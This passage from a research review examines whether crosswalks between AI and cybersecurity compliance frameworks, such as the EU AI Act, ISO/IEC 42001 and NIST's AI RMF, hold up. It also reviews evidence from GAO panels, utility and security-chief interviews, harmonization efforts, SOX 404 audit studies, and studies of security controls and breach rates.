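| Each partial match counts as half | 23.5 / 31 | 76% |
| Each partial match counts in full | 30 / 31 | 97% |
| Partial matches count in full, without the out-of-scope item | 30 / 30 | 100% |

None of these scores shows what the partial matches lack. For example, Article 26(1) requires organizations to use high-risk AI according to the provider's instructions, and four of Saxton's controls partly match it. Under these controls, a company obtains the instructions, approves a purpose for the system, and watches for other uses. But according to Saxton's note, the company doesn't have to build the instructions into its approvals, staff guidance and monitoring. Because all four controls lack this requirement, a company could file the instructions away, operate every control, and still use the system incorrectly.

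Even the direct matches assume that the company operates each control at Level 3 of Saxton's scale. The score also depends on the choice of how many items to count. Splitting one well-covered article into five items would raise the score without any change in what the company does.

This mapping is one author's illustration and does not measure how well companies comply with the Act. Saxton drafted it with AI assistance on November 9, 2026, and reviewed it the next day. Another mapper might well classify some of the partial matches as direct. The notes on what is missing are more useful than any of the percentages, but they are lost when someone copies a score into a presentation.

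### When the rules are of different kinds

Two requirements can ask for much the same activity and still not be interchangeable. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (August 2026), a paper on ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act, Dhiman argues that matching individual controls can't show when a mapping "silently fails". The three texts differ in legal force, in what they govern and in what they mean by risk. A table of matched controls usually has no column for these differences, so readers can't tell from it which matches have failed.

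Suppose a company sells software that sorts hospital scans so that radiologists see the urgent ones first, and the company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. A crosswalk matches the standard's clause on risk assessment to Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which requires a risk management system. The match is reasonable because both require someone to identify risks and deal with them.

But the certificate covers only how the company manages AI. The Act requires evidence about the product itself, including its accuracy, its data and how a radiologist can overrule it, so the certificate doesn't show that the product is safe. Dhiman calls it a "category error" to treat such a certificate as evidence of legal compliance. The Act lets a company presume compliance if it follows standards the EU has adopted for that purpose, but an ordinary ISO certificate doesn't have that effect.

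The difference in what counts as risk can cause problems in a common control set. The Act classes an AI system that scores people's credit as high-risk because credit scoring is on its list of high-risk uses. A bank that follows the AI RMF measures the risk in its own setting and might reasonably conclude that little remains after its safeguards. If the bank's register has a single box for "risk level", it can hold only one of these answers, and if that is the bank's own rating, staff may skip duties that the law still imposes. Dhiman proposes recording each framework's answer separately, which seems clearly right and takes very little work.

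A voluntary certificate plainly isn't a legal finding, but Dhiman's cases are hypothetical, so they can't show how often companies confuse the two. Dhiman also hasn't tested the proposed replacement in an organization. In the credit-scoring case, one set of records is supposed to serve certification, internal risk management and legal compliance. It could do so only if it included separate evidence about the particular system, which would reduce the promised savings.

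### Do different mappers agree?

Few studies have directly tested how reliable mappings between AI frameworks are. Butt and colleagues, Eisenberg and colleagues, Saxton, and Dhiman all published mappings without measuring how often independent mappers would make the same matches. The closest evidence comes from related tasks.

Before matching a law to another framework, a mapper has to decide which parts of the law contain requirements. People seem to agree fairly well on this. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), annotators marked such clauses in the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, and their agreement on 50 shared clauses was 0.81 (Krippendorff's alpha).

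Hamer and colleagues came closer to testing a mapping. Two researchers independently judged 437 possible matches between attack methods and security tasks, and agreed on all but 26 (94% agreement). They would have agreed on about 60% by chance, so their Cohen's kappa, another measure that allows for chance, was 0.85. This suggests that people can apply a clear question consistently. But both researchers were on the same team, and they answered yes or no to whether a task reduces an attack. Choosing among NIST's five relations for two vaguely worded AI requirements is probably harder.

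Different methods of finding matches agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.1. Before those 437 judgments, the team had looked for matches in four ways: following chains of existing crosswalks, asking a language model, matching ATT&CK's own list of defenses to the tasks, and reading 106 reports on three major attacks. Of the 4,458 distinct matches that at least one method proposed, only 251 had the support of three.

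The methods disagreed a good deal, but that result overstates how much, because some of them proposed far fewer matches than others. In an earlier version of the study, *Closing the Chain* (2025), matching the defenses produced 548 candidates and reading the reports produced 296. Any match that three of the four methods support must come from at least one of these two, so at most 844 of the 4,366 candidates in that version could have passed, and 235 did.

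Even experts who accept a mapping between frameworks may disagree about whether a company's evidence satisfies a requirement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated each technical document from 1 to 5 for its probable compliance with an article of the AI Act. Their scores were usually fairly close, but for one credit-scoring system, two gave the top score for compliance with Article 9 and the third gave the lowest.

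### Language models and the missing answer key

*Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026) points out that a language model can map one framework to another in minutes and give a plausible reason for every match. Plausible reasons make errors harder to spot, so the matches need testing.

Hamer and colleagues tested several models on 150 pairs of attack methods and security tasks. They compared the models' answers with those of two researchers, who had judged the pairs separately and then settled their disagreements. GPT-4o-mini, the model the team chose, agreed with the researchers' final answers on 82% of the pairs. It was a small, cheap model from 2024, and today's models would probably do considerably better.

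Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a mapping's reliability, because most pairs of requirements are unrelated. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pairs are real matches, and that a model finds 40 of them but also reports 95 false ones. It classifies 895 pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 89.5%, but about 70% of the matches it reports are false. A model that rejected every pair would score 95% without finding any matches. A company needs to know what share of the reported matches are real, because false matches can create gaps. It also needs to know what share of the real matches the model found, because missed matches lead to repeated work.

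Finding the right answers to test against is also difficult. Farinha mapped a large collection of software security documents to 75 common objectives, and used references that NIST had published as an outside check. If NIST links a task in its own guidance to an item in another standard, both should end up under the same objective. Farinha also shuffled the references at random to see how much agreement would occur by chance. An automated mapping, which linked texts with similar language, went through a looser version of the test, and Farinha compared it with the Secure Controls Framework too:

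| Mapping and test | Real references | Shuffled references |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by hand: same main objective (NIST, 138 pairs) | 42.8% | 8.7% |
| Reviewed by hand: at least one objective in common (NIST, 138 pairs) | 70.3% | 21.2% |
| Automated: at least one broad domain in common (NIST, 35 items) | 100% | 98.2% |
| Automated: at least one broad domain in common (Secure Controls Framework, 355 items) | 97.5% | 97.3% |

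The automated mapping has the highest scores but the least evidence to support them. There were only ten domains, and each item was linked to about half of them. Two random selections of five domains out of ten share at least one 251 times out of 252, so almost any mapping would pass a test that requires only one shared domain. Farinha reported the two high scores in earlier papers and now rejects them as evidence that the mapping is accurate.

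The hand-reviewed mapping did much better than chance, but fewer than half of the pairs shared a main objective. The other pairs may still be valid, because Scarfone and colleagues describe these NIST references as the simplest kind of crosswalk, which records only that two items are related. Farinha had used an earlier run of the same test to correct some of the mappings, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

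Farinha also checked 30 links from each mapping and judged 63% of the automated links to objectives wrong, compared with 17% of the hand-reviewed ones. With so few links, the error rate for the hand-reviewed mapping could easily be double or half that. Farinha also made that mapping, and no independent expert has reviewed it.

*AspisAI* (2026) reports an even smaller test, which compares seven matches between security standards with NIST's official references. Four were identical, and the other three pointed to a different control in the same family. A mapping that was right only half the time would get at least four of seven right in half of all such tests.

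Even an accurate mapping goes out of date. Butt and colleagues planned for the AI Act's high-risk duties to apply from August 2026, though they noted a proposal to delay them. According to Dhiman, the EU agreed in May to postpone those duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Colorado has repealed and replaced the law that Eisenberg and colleagues used as their test, and at least five of the documents that Farinha mapped have newer versions. If a company links its controls to six frameworks, and each changes once every three years, it has to recheck part of the mapping about twice a year.

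## Surveys, interviews and attempts to merge the rules

People who work under several regimes can describe how many hours repeated requirements take and whether security suffers while staff fill in forms, which a crosswalk can't show. Many of them would benefit from fewer rules, which may bias their accounts. Most of the detailed accounts come from computer security, where governments and companies have also tried to merge the rules.

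### What industry representatives told GAO

In 2025 GAO brought together 19 people from industries that have to follow federal security rules, 12 in May and seven in September. They mostly described the burden of complying. GAO reported that one participant in May said up to seven auditors could ask the same organization for the same information. A few said that companies hire people for security expertise and then reassign them to compliance work. GAO also reported that one participant in September worked in a sector that already reports incidents to its regulator within an hour. That participant expected a pending rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA to add a second report within 72 hours.

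A few of the May participants also credited the rules, saying it had been hard to get executives to invest in security before federal rules existed. If that is common, the earlier calculation about paperwork, which assumed a fixed budget, is too pessimistic for some companies.

GAO's method favored people with complaints. GAO chose participants at random, but only from organizations that had commented on CISA's proposed rule or answered a White House request for views on harmonization. Organizations content with the rules had less reason to write in. Only four of the 19 participants came from organizations that run the systems in question: Google, the payments company Fiserv, the engine maker Cummins and the water utility AlexRenew. The other 15 represented trade associations and other groups, many of which lobby for lighter regulation.

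GAO's wording can also make agreement look broader than it was. In its account of the May panels, "several" means five to eight of the 12 participants, which can be fewer than half. In its account of the September panel, "a few" can mean one person.

GAO published another report on industry's views in September 2026. Geller (2026) wrote in *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* that representatives of three sectors had identified rules they considered conflicting or redundant. A consultant's account, Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), describes the same complaint from GAO's panel and CISA's public meetings, that one incident at a utility can require several reports, each with its own deadline and definitions.

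Published deadlines also support the companies' complaint. In *Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations*, Healey and Dab (2024) found that most states require companies to report a data breach within 60 days, but the limits range from one day to 90. Some federal agencies allow three days and others four. Healey and Dab also counted 13 separate forms and 10 websites. A company with customers in every state has to work through these requirements, though the deadlines alone don't show how long that takes.

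### How much time compliance takes

In a three-hour discussion, a few of GAO's May participants (two to four people) said that upwards of 50% of their staff's time went to complying with security rules. GAO reported this as an opinion. Bank trade groups have told Congress for years that security teams spend 40% or more of their time on compliance. Some in the industry claim that 40% to 78% of resources are wasted. These waste claims are best treated as advocacy, because they come from groups that want fewer rules and because a credible estimate would need a method for separating wasted work from useful work.

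Even a single well-written rule would require some of the time teams now spend on compliance, and some of that work is security, such as checking who still has access to a system. Suppose a team of ten spends half its time on compliance, and a quarter of that work repeats something the team has already done. Merging the rules perfectly would then free 12.5% of the team's time, or a little more than one person's time. If only a tenth of the work is repetition, it would free 5%. The size of the problem therefore depends mostly on the repeated share, which the headline figures don't include.

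The *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024) from ONCD, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, has a similar weakness. It summarizes opinions that ONCD had requested. Its first finding is that the lack of harmonization "harms cybersecurity outcomes", and it adds that many respondents said compliance spending drew resources from security. Opinions that security got worse are much weaker evidence than a count of breaches or unpatched machines.

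Several of the companies on GAO's September panel also wanted agencies to measure whether their rules work. One suggested testing whether reports made within 48 hours are more useful than reports made within 72.

### Controls that no rule required

Companies also add their own controls where they think the rules leave them at risk. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 American security professionals, and 37 said their organizations had gone beyond what compliance required. Only ten thought compliance protected their organization from most threats, while 23 thought it didn't and seven were unsure.

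These answers are more relevant here than an audit of one text because they concern combinations of rules. The 40 respondents reported 88 uses of the five most common standards, so the average organization followed at least two. Even so, 12 respondents said that compliance fails against sophisticated attackers, ten mentioned new kinds of threat, and seven mentioned insiders.

The respondents reported 300 extra measures in total. The most common was multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Although the survey had no question about past breaches, 21 people said that a security incident had led their organization to add a measure. One healthcare manager had installed the antivirus software that the rules required, suffered a breach anyway, and then bought a tool that looks for normal programs behaving suspiciously. Companies can therefore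 close gaps in the rules themselves, but they often do so only after somebody has exploited them.

The figure of 37 out of 40 is probably somewhat too high. Respondents ticked measures on a list of 18, each of which goes beyond at least one standard, though not necessarily one that the respondent's organization follows. Stevens and colleagues checked many of the answers and judged that nearly all of these measures did exceed the respondents' standards, but they didn't read the supplementary documents that accompany some standards. Other standards are too vague to check. Under NIST's cybersecurity framework, authentication should be "commensurate with the risk", so it's unclear whether a phone code meets that requirement or exceeds it. The researchers also recruited through personal contacts and social media, which probably attracted people with strong views about compliance.

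The only respondent from finance thought the standards were sufficient "because there are SO many". On this view, the rules cover the risks but are hard to apply flexibly enough to keep up with attackers. One response is weak evidence, but finance has perhaps the most overlapping rules of any sector, so it would be a good place to repeat the survey.

### The burden of a single regime

Some of the burden that companies attribute to overlapping frameworks would exist under a single one. American electric utilities, for example, have had to follow one set of security standards, NERC CIP, since 2008. In *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), Sahin, Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had written, followed or audited these standards. All 22 valued the standards as a baseline but also said that preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time.

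A consultant described a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen interviewees said some utilities take people off operations and maintenance to prepare, and ten thought the effort was out of proportion to its security value. Nine described mock audits, in which staff rehearse their answers. One consultant plays a mean auditor and then an overly friendly one, to teach staff not to volunteer information.

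The standards create work of doubtful value. They allow no errors, so a utility that installs 99.9% of its patches on time is still in violation and has to report itself. Staff must review new patches every 35 days. Suppliers often don't say which updates concern security, so staff also have to sort them and document the result. Sixteen people said that detailed requirements can become insecure if nobody updates them. For example, the password rule requires a mix of character types, which excludes the long, simple passphrases that security experts now prefer.

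None of this comes from overlap, so merging NERC CIP with another framework wouldn't fix it. The interviews support the prediction that frameworks take time from other work, and they indicate that one demanding framework is enough to do this. They don't show that the grid became less secure as a result, because nobody compared utilities' controls before and after an audit.

The interviewees' complaints are more believable because most of them also supported fines, which people who simply wanted less regulation would be unlikely to do. Nineteen of the 22 had worked on implementing the standards, so they had reason to want lighter requirements. Yet 17 of the 22 considered fines essential, and 12 thought existing fines were too weak to deter violations.

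Interviewees also said that auditors reached different conclusions from the same text. Sixteen said that some auditors come from office computing and don't understand equipment that has to run around the clock. GAO's May participants saw the least progress on proposals for agencies to accept each other's audits. Accepting another agency's audit would save the company a visit, but the second agency could also be relying on mistakes the first auditor made by not understanding the equipment.

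### Certificates for other people's auditors

Customers and insurers impose requirements too. Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, interviewed 16 current and former security chiefs in 2023. The median interviewee's work was shaped by four compliance standards. One interviewee had obtained certification under the payment card standard for a company that held no credit card numbers. No regulator had asked for it, but several customers had wanted the certificate because it helped them with their own auditors.

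Another chief had to have staff analyze logs by hand because a government contract prohibited automated analysis. When an insurer asked a third to confirm that the company dealt with critical weaknesses within 24 hours, the chief replied that no company can. Merging federal regulations might not remove any of these demands. Private customers can require any certificate they like in a contract, and they may keep asking for the familiar one long after a better alternative exists.

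Half of the security chiefs thought that compliance made security easier or was closely aligned with it, and half thought that it slowed security down or wasn't enough. Several led with the compliance requirement when they wanted money for a project, because executives couldn't question it. Security chiefs therefore gain from some rules and lose from others, which probably makes them more reliable sources than trade associations. But Ruth and colleagues found many of them through professional contacts, and 16 people can't represent all American companies.

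### AI governance staff

There is less evidence about the people who do this work for AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries for a 2025 report, and 77% said that their organizations were working on AI governance. The association produced the report with Credo AI, the software vendor whose staff wrote the Unified Control Framework. The result shows that many organizations have started this work, but it gives little indication of how much of the work is repetition.

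The cost figures in the political debate are even weaker. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Tanenblatt, 2026) cites PerceptIn, a self-driving startup that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 for each deployment. This is only one company, and two people who work on regulatory risk at a law firm wrote the article. A self-driving vehicle also has to meet road safety rules that would apply even without state AI laws. The figure may be accurate for PerceptIn, but it is a poor guide to what a chatbot developer would pay.

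Small organizations may still have a problem. Participants in GAO's panels and in the Brookings Institution dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarized said separately that small organizations suffer most, because they face many of the same rules with fewer specialists. But in the grid interviews, seven of the 22 interviewees said that small utilities struggle with flexible rules and need step-by-step instructions, whereas large ones have staff who can work out their own solutions. A shorter, more general framework might therefore save large developers time but leave small ones unsure what to do.

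### Federal harmonization stalls

American officials have tried to harmonize security rules under two administrations. In June 2024 ONCD's *We Need to Harmonize Cybersecurity Regulations* (2024) conceded that the problem had existed for decades and that the trend was toward more fragmentation. GAO reviewed the main efforts two years later:

| Effort | Purpose | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forum of federal regulators | Make agencies' security work more consistent | Inactive since late 2024 |
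| Eight recommendations from September 2023 | Common definitions and deadlines for incident reports | No published account of progress |
| White House memorandum of April 2024 | A harmonization plan by April 2025 | Paused while the administration reviews the memorandum |
| CISA's incident reporting rule | Reports from companies in all critical sectors | Final version delayed from May to September 2026 |
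| National cyber strategy of March 2026 | Fewer burdensome rules | No implementation plan |

GAO also sent ONCD questions about its plans in September 2025 and had received no answers by the following June.

CISA's rule could reduce duplication or add to it. Several of GAO's May participants thought it could make incident reports more consistent if CISA implemented it well. But the existing rules would stay in force, and GAO warned, according to Cybersecurity Dive, that without harmonization the new rule would worsen redundancy, particularly in heavily regulated sectors such as finance. CISA intends to explore an exception that would let a bank that already files a substantially similar report satisfy both regimes with one submission. Whether the rule helps or burdens companies depends largely on how many agencies agree to such an exception.

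A Senate bill would go further. Mondaq's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* says it would create a committee to write baseline requirements for every sector and test them in a pilot program. A version of the bill failed in the previous Congress. The pilot is the most valuable part, because officials could record how many hours participating companies spent on compliance before and after the change.

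The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, argues in *Why Cyber Regulatory Harmonization Won’t Work* that this approach is hopeless. It complains that a harmonization plan would take eight years, during which the country would endure nearly six billion cyberattacks. The complaint about speed is harder to dismiss than the attack figure, which is rhetoric because it includes attacks that no change in the rules would prevent.

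Smaller efforts have done better. By March 2026, according to GAO, agencies had carried out 11 of the 12 recommendations from its 2020 study of the conflicting rules that states must follow, up from eight in 2024. A few named agencies had to coordinate on specific rules, which is much easier than rewriting the rules of 37 agencies. A completed recommendation shows only that the agencies acted, and GAO would have to survey the states again to learn whether their staff saved any time.

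### A merged profile for finance

In 2018 the financial industry published its own cybersecurity profile, which condensed about 2,300 regulatory provisions into 277 statements for a firm to assess itself against. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit that the industry supports, now maintains the profile, and the 2024 version has 318 statements. Because the whole sector shares this set of controls, one group of specialists can map the regulations to it instead of each bank's staff doing so separately.

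Regulators have tolerated the profile more than adopted it. When a council of federal bank supervisors retired its own security assessment tool in August 2025, it listed the profile among the alternatives banks could consider but endorsed none of them. A bank can therefore organize its evidence around the profile, but an examiner can still ask for something else.

As with the merged controls for transport systems, the work probably falls by less than the number of statements does, because the underlying provisions still apply. Having fewer statements does save reading and sorting, which GAO's participants counted among their costs. The number of statements doesn't show how much time this saves or whether firms that use the profile have fewer breaches.

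An AI counterpart followed in February 2026, when the US Treasury released a risk management framework that the Cyber Risk Institute had developed for financial firms. It adapts NIST's AI RMF into 230 control objectives, and firms that have barely begun to use AI have fewer to meet. Banks may find it much more usable than the AI RMF itself. However, it doesn't replace the AI RMF or the OCC's framework for bank examiners, so for now a national bank has one more document to consult. It will reduce duplication only if examiners accept work done under it.

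### Reporting once

Another approach leaves the rules unchanged but gives companies one place to send their reports. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting incidents under five EU laws, which cover network security, data protection, financial firms, electronic identity and critical facilities. A company would submit its information once, and the EU's cybersecurity agency would run the system that passes it to the right authorities, so each authority would still have the chance to notice a problem.

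The same proposal would change data protection law so that companies notify regulators only of breaches that pose a high risk to people, and have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. That would save work because regulators would be told about fewer breaches, whereas sending one report to several offices only removes duplicate filing. The five laws don't include the AI Act, so a developer would still report a serious AI incident separately.

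Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state duties by complying with federal standards instead, if the federal requirements are "substantially equivalent". Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law, so these clauses have had little to apply to.

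If federal standards arrive, somebody will have to decide whether they are equivalent to state rules, and the usual problems of mapping one set of rules onto another will return. A federal duty to report incidents might match California's except in how it defines an incident. Treating the two as equivalent would save developers a report, but incidents that only California's definition covers would go unreported.

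### Leaving the paperwork to AI

AI may make duplicate rules so cheap to follow that merging them hardly matters. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Healey and Pearl (2026) call the cost of duplicative and otherwise inefficient rules a "harmonization tax". They expect AI to remove much of this cost, especially for rules that are duplicative or burdensome, and mostly without the most advanced agents. They still want smarter regulations, but think harmonizing them matters less now than it ever has.

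The grid interviews support part of this. Twelve interviewees wanted simpler ways to gather evidence, and one described collecting much of it by hand in spreadsheets and Word documents. Today's AI can turn one set of records into six differently formatted reports. In the earlier model of a team with a fixed budget, such automation lowers the overhead of each framework, so an extra framework doesn't have to do as much good to be worth adding.

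Other burdens are less likely to disappear. Better drafting cannot help a company comply with two rules that contradict each other. A utility that rehearses its staff for an adversarial audit would probably still do so if software prepared the file. AI can also wrongly treat different requirements as equivalent, and a company that no longer reads the rules closely is less likely to notice. And if reports take companies almost no effort to produce, agencies will have less reason to ask for only what they need, so the volume of reporting could grow until nobody reads it.

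If AI makes compliance paperwork easier to produce, a company could also more easily write a convincing description of a control that barely exists. Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, suggests using the technology instead to replace checklists with automation and continuous testing. A program that tries every hour to copy a model's weights without permission would provide better evidence of security than a policy forbidding such copying, however many frameworks require the policy. Participants in the Brookings dialogue wanted some scrutiny of organizations that use AI to carry out governance, which seems sensible when they are governing AI systems.

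### Reasons to keep some differences

Most participants in GAO's panels wanted more consistent rules, but they disagreed about who should make them consistent. In May, a few participants wanted a single body with authority over the other agencies. In September, one participant liked the idea, but several others feared that it would produce one-size-fits-all rules and lose each sector's expertise. Their objection deserves some weight, because they represented industries that the change would supposedly save money, and because sectors such as hospitals and pipelines have different equipment and emergencies.

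Participants in the Brookings dialogue didn't see the number of AI frameworks as the problem in itself, and they warned that harmonization can drift toward the lowest common denominator. The text that several governments can most easily agree on is often the one that requires the least. Participants therefore wanted jurisdictions to remain free to set stricter rules. Tanner and colleagues don't give an example of AI rules that were weakened this way, so the danger is plausible but not yet demonstrated. The EU's proposal on data breaches shows how it could happen, since an effort to simplify reporting also raised the threshold for it.

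One participant proposed a distinction that would avoid some of these disputes. Computer systems that exchange information need to be interoperable, meaning they use the same formats and terms, but laws need only be compatible, meaning a company can obey all of them even where they differ. A shared form for reporting AI incidents would provide interoperability without requiring California and the EU to agree on which incidents are serious.

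Participants in the dialogue also discussed Singapore, which has worked on testing instead of merging texts. Its AI assurance program matches companies with outside testers who check for specific problems, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. The program needed no new legislation, and enough companies took part that Singapore added an accreditation scheme for the testers. Companies evidently find the tests worthwhile, but their participation doesn't show whether the tested systems later caused less harm.

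## Outcome studies: do controls and certificates reduce failures?

The most direct way to learn whether a control or certificate works is to count failures, usually corrected accounts in financial control and data breaches in computer security. Both counts leave out undiscovered failures. This can make good checks look bad, because a company that looks harder for errors finds more of them.

### Two layers of checks on company accounts

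Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers a company's internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of its published accounts. One such control is a rule that the person who approves a payment can't also record it. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess these controls each year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) also requires larger companies to have an outside auditor test the controls and publish an opinion, called an attestation.

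GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) lists the companies that, as of June 2025, did not need an auditor to attest to their internal controls. They include companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and those with less than $700 million if their revenue is below $100 million. Recently listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion are exempt for up to five years.

The Act doesn't name a framework for judging controls, but nearly all American companies use one from COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, requires managers to use a recognized framework and confirmed in 2003 that COSO's qualifies. Auditors have to use the same framework as the managers they audit, so a company that chose an unusual one would also need an auditor who knew it. Sharing a framework lets auditors reuse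 much of the managers' documentation, but both may then overlook whatever COSO leaves out.

The first auditing standard for Section 404, from 2004, made auditors repeat work by requiring one opinion on whether the controls worked and another on the managers' assessment of them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for these auditors, replaced the standard in 2007. The new one dropped the opinion on the managers' assessment, required auditors to concentrate on controls that could let a serious error through, and let them rely more on tests by the company's own staff.

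Audit fees suggest that the 2007 standard helped. In a study that GAO reviewed, fees rose by more than 50% at companies that lost their exemption between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% at companies that were already subject to the auditor's check. In GAO's own sample from 2019 to 2023, the median rise after losing the exemption was 13%, or $219,000. The samples differ, and some companies now pay auditors to start on the controls a year early, so the standard probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that small companies still paid proportionately more under it.

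Companies may also find a regime more demanding over time even if its text stays the same. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and blamed PCAOB's requirements. PCAOB officials answered that the standard hadn't changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently.

### What the auditor adds

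Size thresholds make Section 404 easier to study than most rules. A company with $74 million of publicly held shares is much like one with $76 million, but in the early years only the larger one had to comply. If the two then diverge, the law is a likely reason. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this threshold and another at $700 million, below which foreign companies could postpone only the auditor's part. Section 404 led companies to report more conservative earnings, which suggests that managers used the leeway in accounting rules less to inflate profits. It also imposed real costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies.

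That result applies only to companies near the thresholds in the years before the 2007 standard, when compliance was most expensive. Some companies may also have kept their share value down to stay exempt, which would make the companies on either side of a threshold less comparable. Market value measures only what shareholders gain or lose, so it leaves out any benefit to lenders or to investors in other companies.

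Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, tried to value the auditor's part alone. As freewritings.law (2018) explains, they compared the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014, and estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in fees from 2007 to 2014. They weighed these savings against two costs of managers wrongly reporting that their controls work. Companies that left weak controls unrepaired performed worse, by $719 million in total, and a $935 million fall in share prices was delayed.

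These two costs shouldn't be added together. A delayed fall in share prices mostly moves money from people who bought the shares in the meantime to people who sold them, and part of the fall may reflect the same poor performance. But $719 million alone is almost twice the saving in fees, so on these figures the auditor's check was worth its cost.

This margin is uncertain, however, because the researchers had to estimate which exempt companies had weak controls that they didn't report. The $388 million also leaves out the staff time that companies save by not dealing with an auditor. If that time were worth another $388 million, the total saving would be $776 million, slightly more than the exemption's cost.

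In June 2025 Ann Wagner, who chairs a House subcommittee on capital markets, called the auditor's attestation a "duplicative audit", according to PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets*. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative*, a study of companies worth less than $150 million, gives this view some support. It reports that serious misstatements became less likely at small companies once their managers had to assess controls, and that the improvement was larger than at slightly bigger companies that also had the auditor's check. But the bigger companies had been under Section 404 since 2004, so they may already have fixed their easiest problems.

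Auditors also miss many problems. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Only 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had a favorable opinion, which changed after the problem became public. In another study, auditors had reported a serious weakness before 36 of 127 frauds (28%). These figures leave out errors that companies avoided because they knew they would be audited. Still, a miss rate of two-thirds is far higher than the 20% assumed in the earlier calculations about multiple checks.

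Correction rates are harder to interpret. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 show that about 2.5% of small exempt companies made a material correction each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had an attestation. These rates include only errors that someone found, and companies with fewer checks may leave more errors undiscovered, so attestation may have reduced errors even though the rates are similar. According to *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the research, financial reporting appears to have improved after the Act, but the evidence that the Act caused the improvement is weak.

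### Do security controls prevent attacks?

Simple comparisons in computer security often make controls look harmful. Companies buy more protection after an attack, and companies with more to steal tend to have both more protection and more attackers.

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analyzed 993 companies from an official Israeli survey. In the past year, 46% of them had faced an attack, including failed attempts. Each additional control a company had, out of 20 listed in the survey, was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an attack.

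To separate cause from effect, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that changes how many controls a company has but doesn't affect attacks in any other way. Their variable was whether a company had fully implemented the government's June 2017 security guidance, which came out well before the attacks in the survey. Companies that had done so had about 1.2 more controls than similar companies that hadn't. Using only this difference, the researchers found that each additional control lowered the chance of an attack by 4.7 percentage points. Having all six of the most basic controls, such as two-factor login, encryption and up-to-date software, lowered it by 38 points. For the riskiest companies (large ones that sell online and use cloud services), the chance fell from 80% to 42%.

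The estimate for the six controls is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a cut of 81 points to a rise of five. The instrument is also open to doubt, because a company that works through more than 140 pages of guidance probably also trains its staff and investigates odd warnings. Those habits could prevent attacks even without extra controls, and the estimated effect of the controls would then wrongly include the effect of the habits.

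Among companies with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance had dealt with an attack, compared with 65% of the others. Gandal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since the others may have installed their controls after an attack. But the difference may also reflect how well companies run the same controls.

The guidance is itself a framework, so the study can also be used to estimate the effect of one framework. If full implementation is associated with 1.2 more controls, and each control lowers the chance of an attack by 4.7 points, then full implementation lowered the chance by about six points. That is probably worth the effort, but it is much less than the 38-point reduction from the basic controls. A company can implement a framework and add few controls, either because it already had them or because much of the framework covers other things.

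### Hospitals that buy security and hospitals that use it

Meyer and Rowan's theory of formal structures implies that a control adopted for appearances does little good. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tested this in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, using data on more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They counted each hospital's security technologies, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers.

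No database records whether a hospital adopts technology symbolically (mainly for show) or substantively (as part of its daily work), so the researchers inferred it. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over the years. They expected symbolic adopters to be small, old, for-profit, religious or teaching hospitals. The group whose chance of a breach rose rapidly did have more of the first four types, but most teaching hospitals were in the other group.

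Having more security technology was not associated with fewer breaches in either group. Among symbolic adopters, the odds of a breach grew about 6% faster per year with each additional technology. Among substantive adopters, they grew about 2% faster, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. By 2013, the model's estimated chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters.

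A gap that large can't apply to many hospitals, because only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals in the 2013 data, about 2%, had a breach that year. If the model fits that year's data, the symbolic group can contain at most about one hospital in 18. The other hospitals had few breaches, whatever their reasons for adopting the technology.

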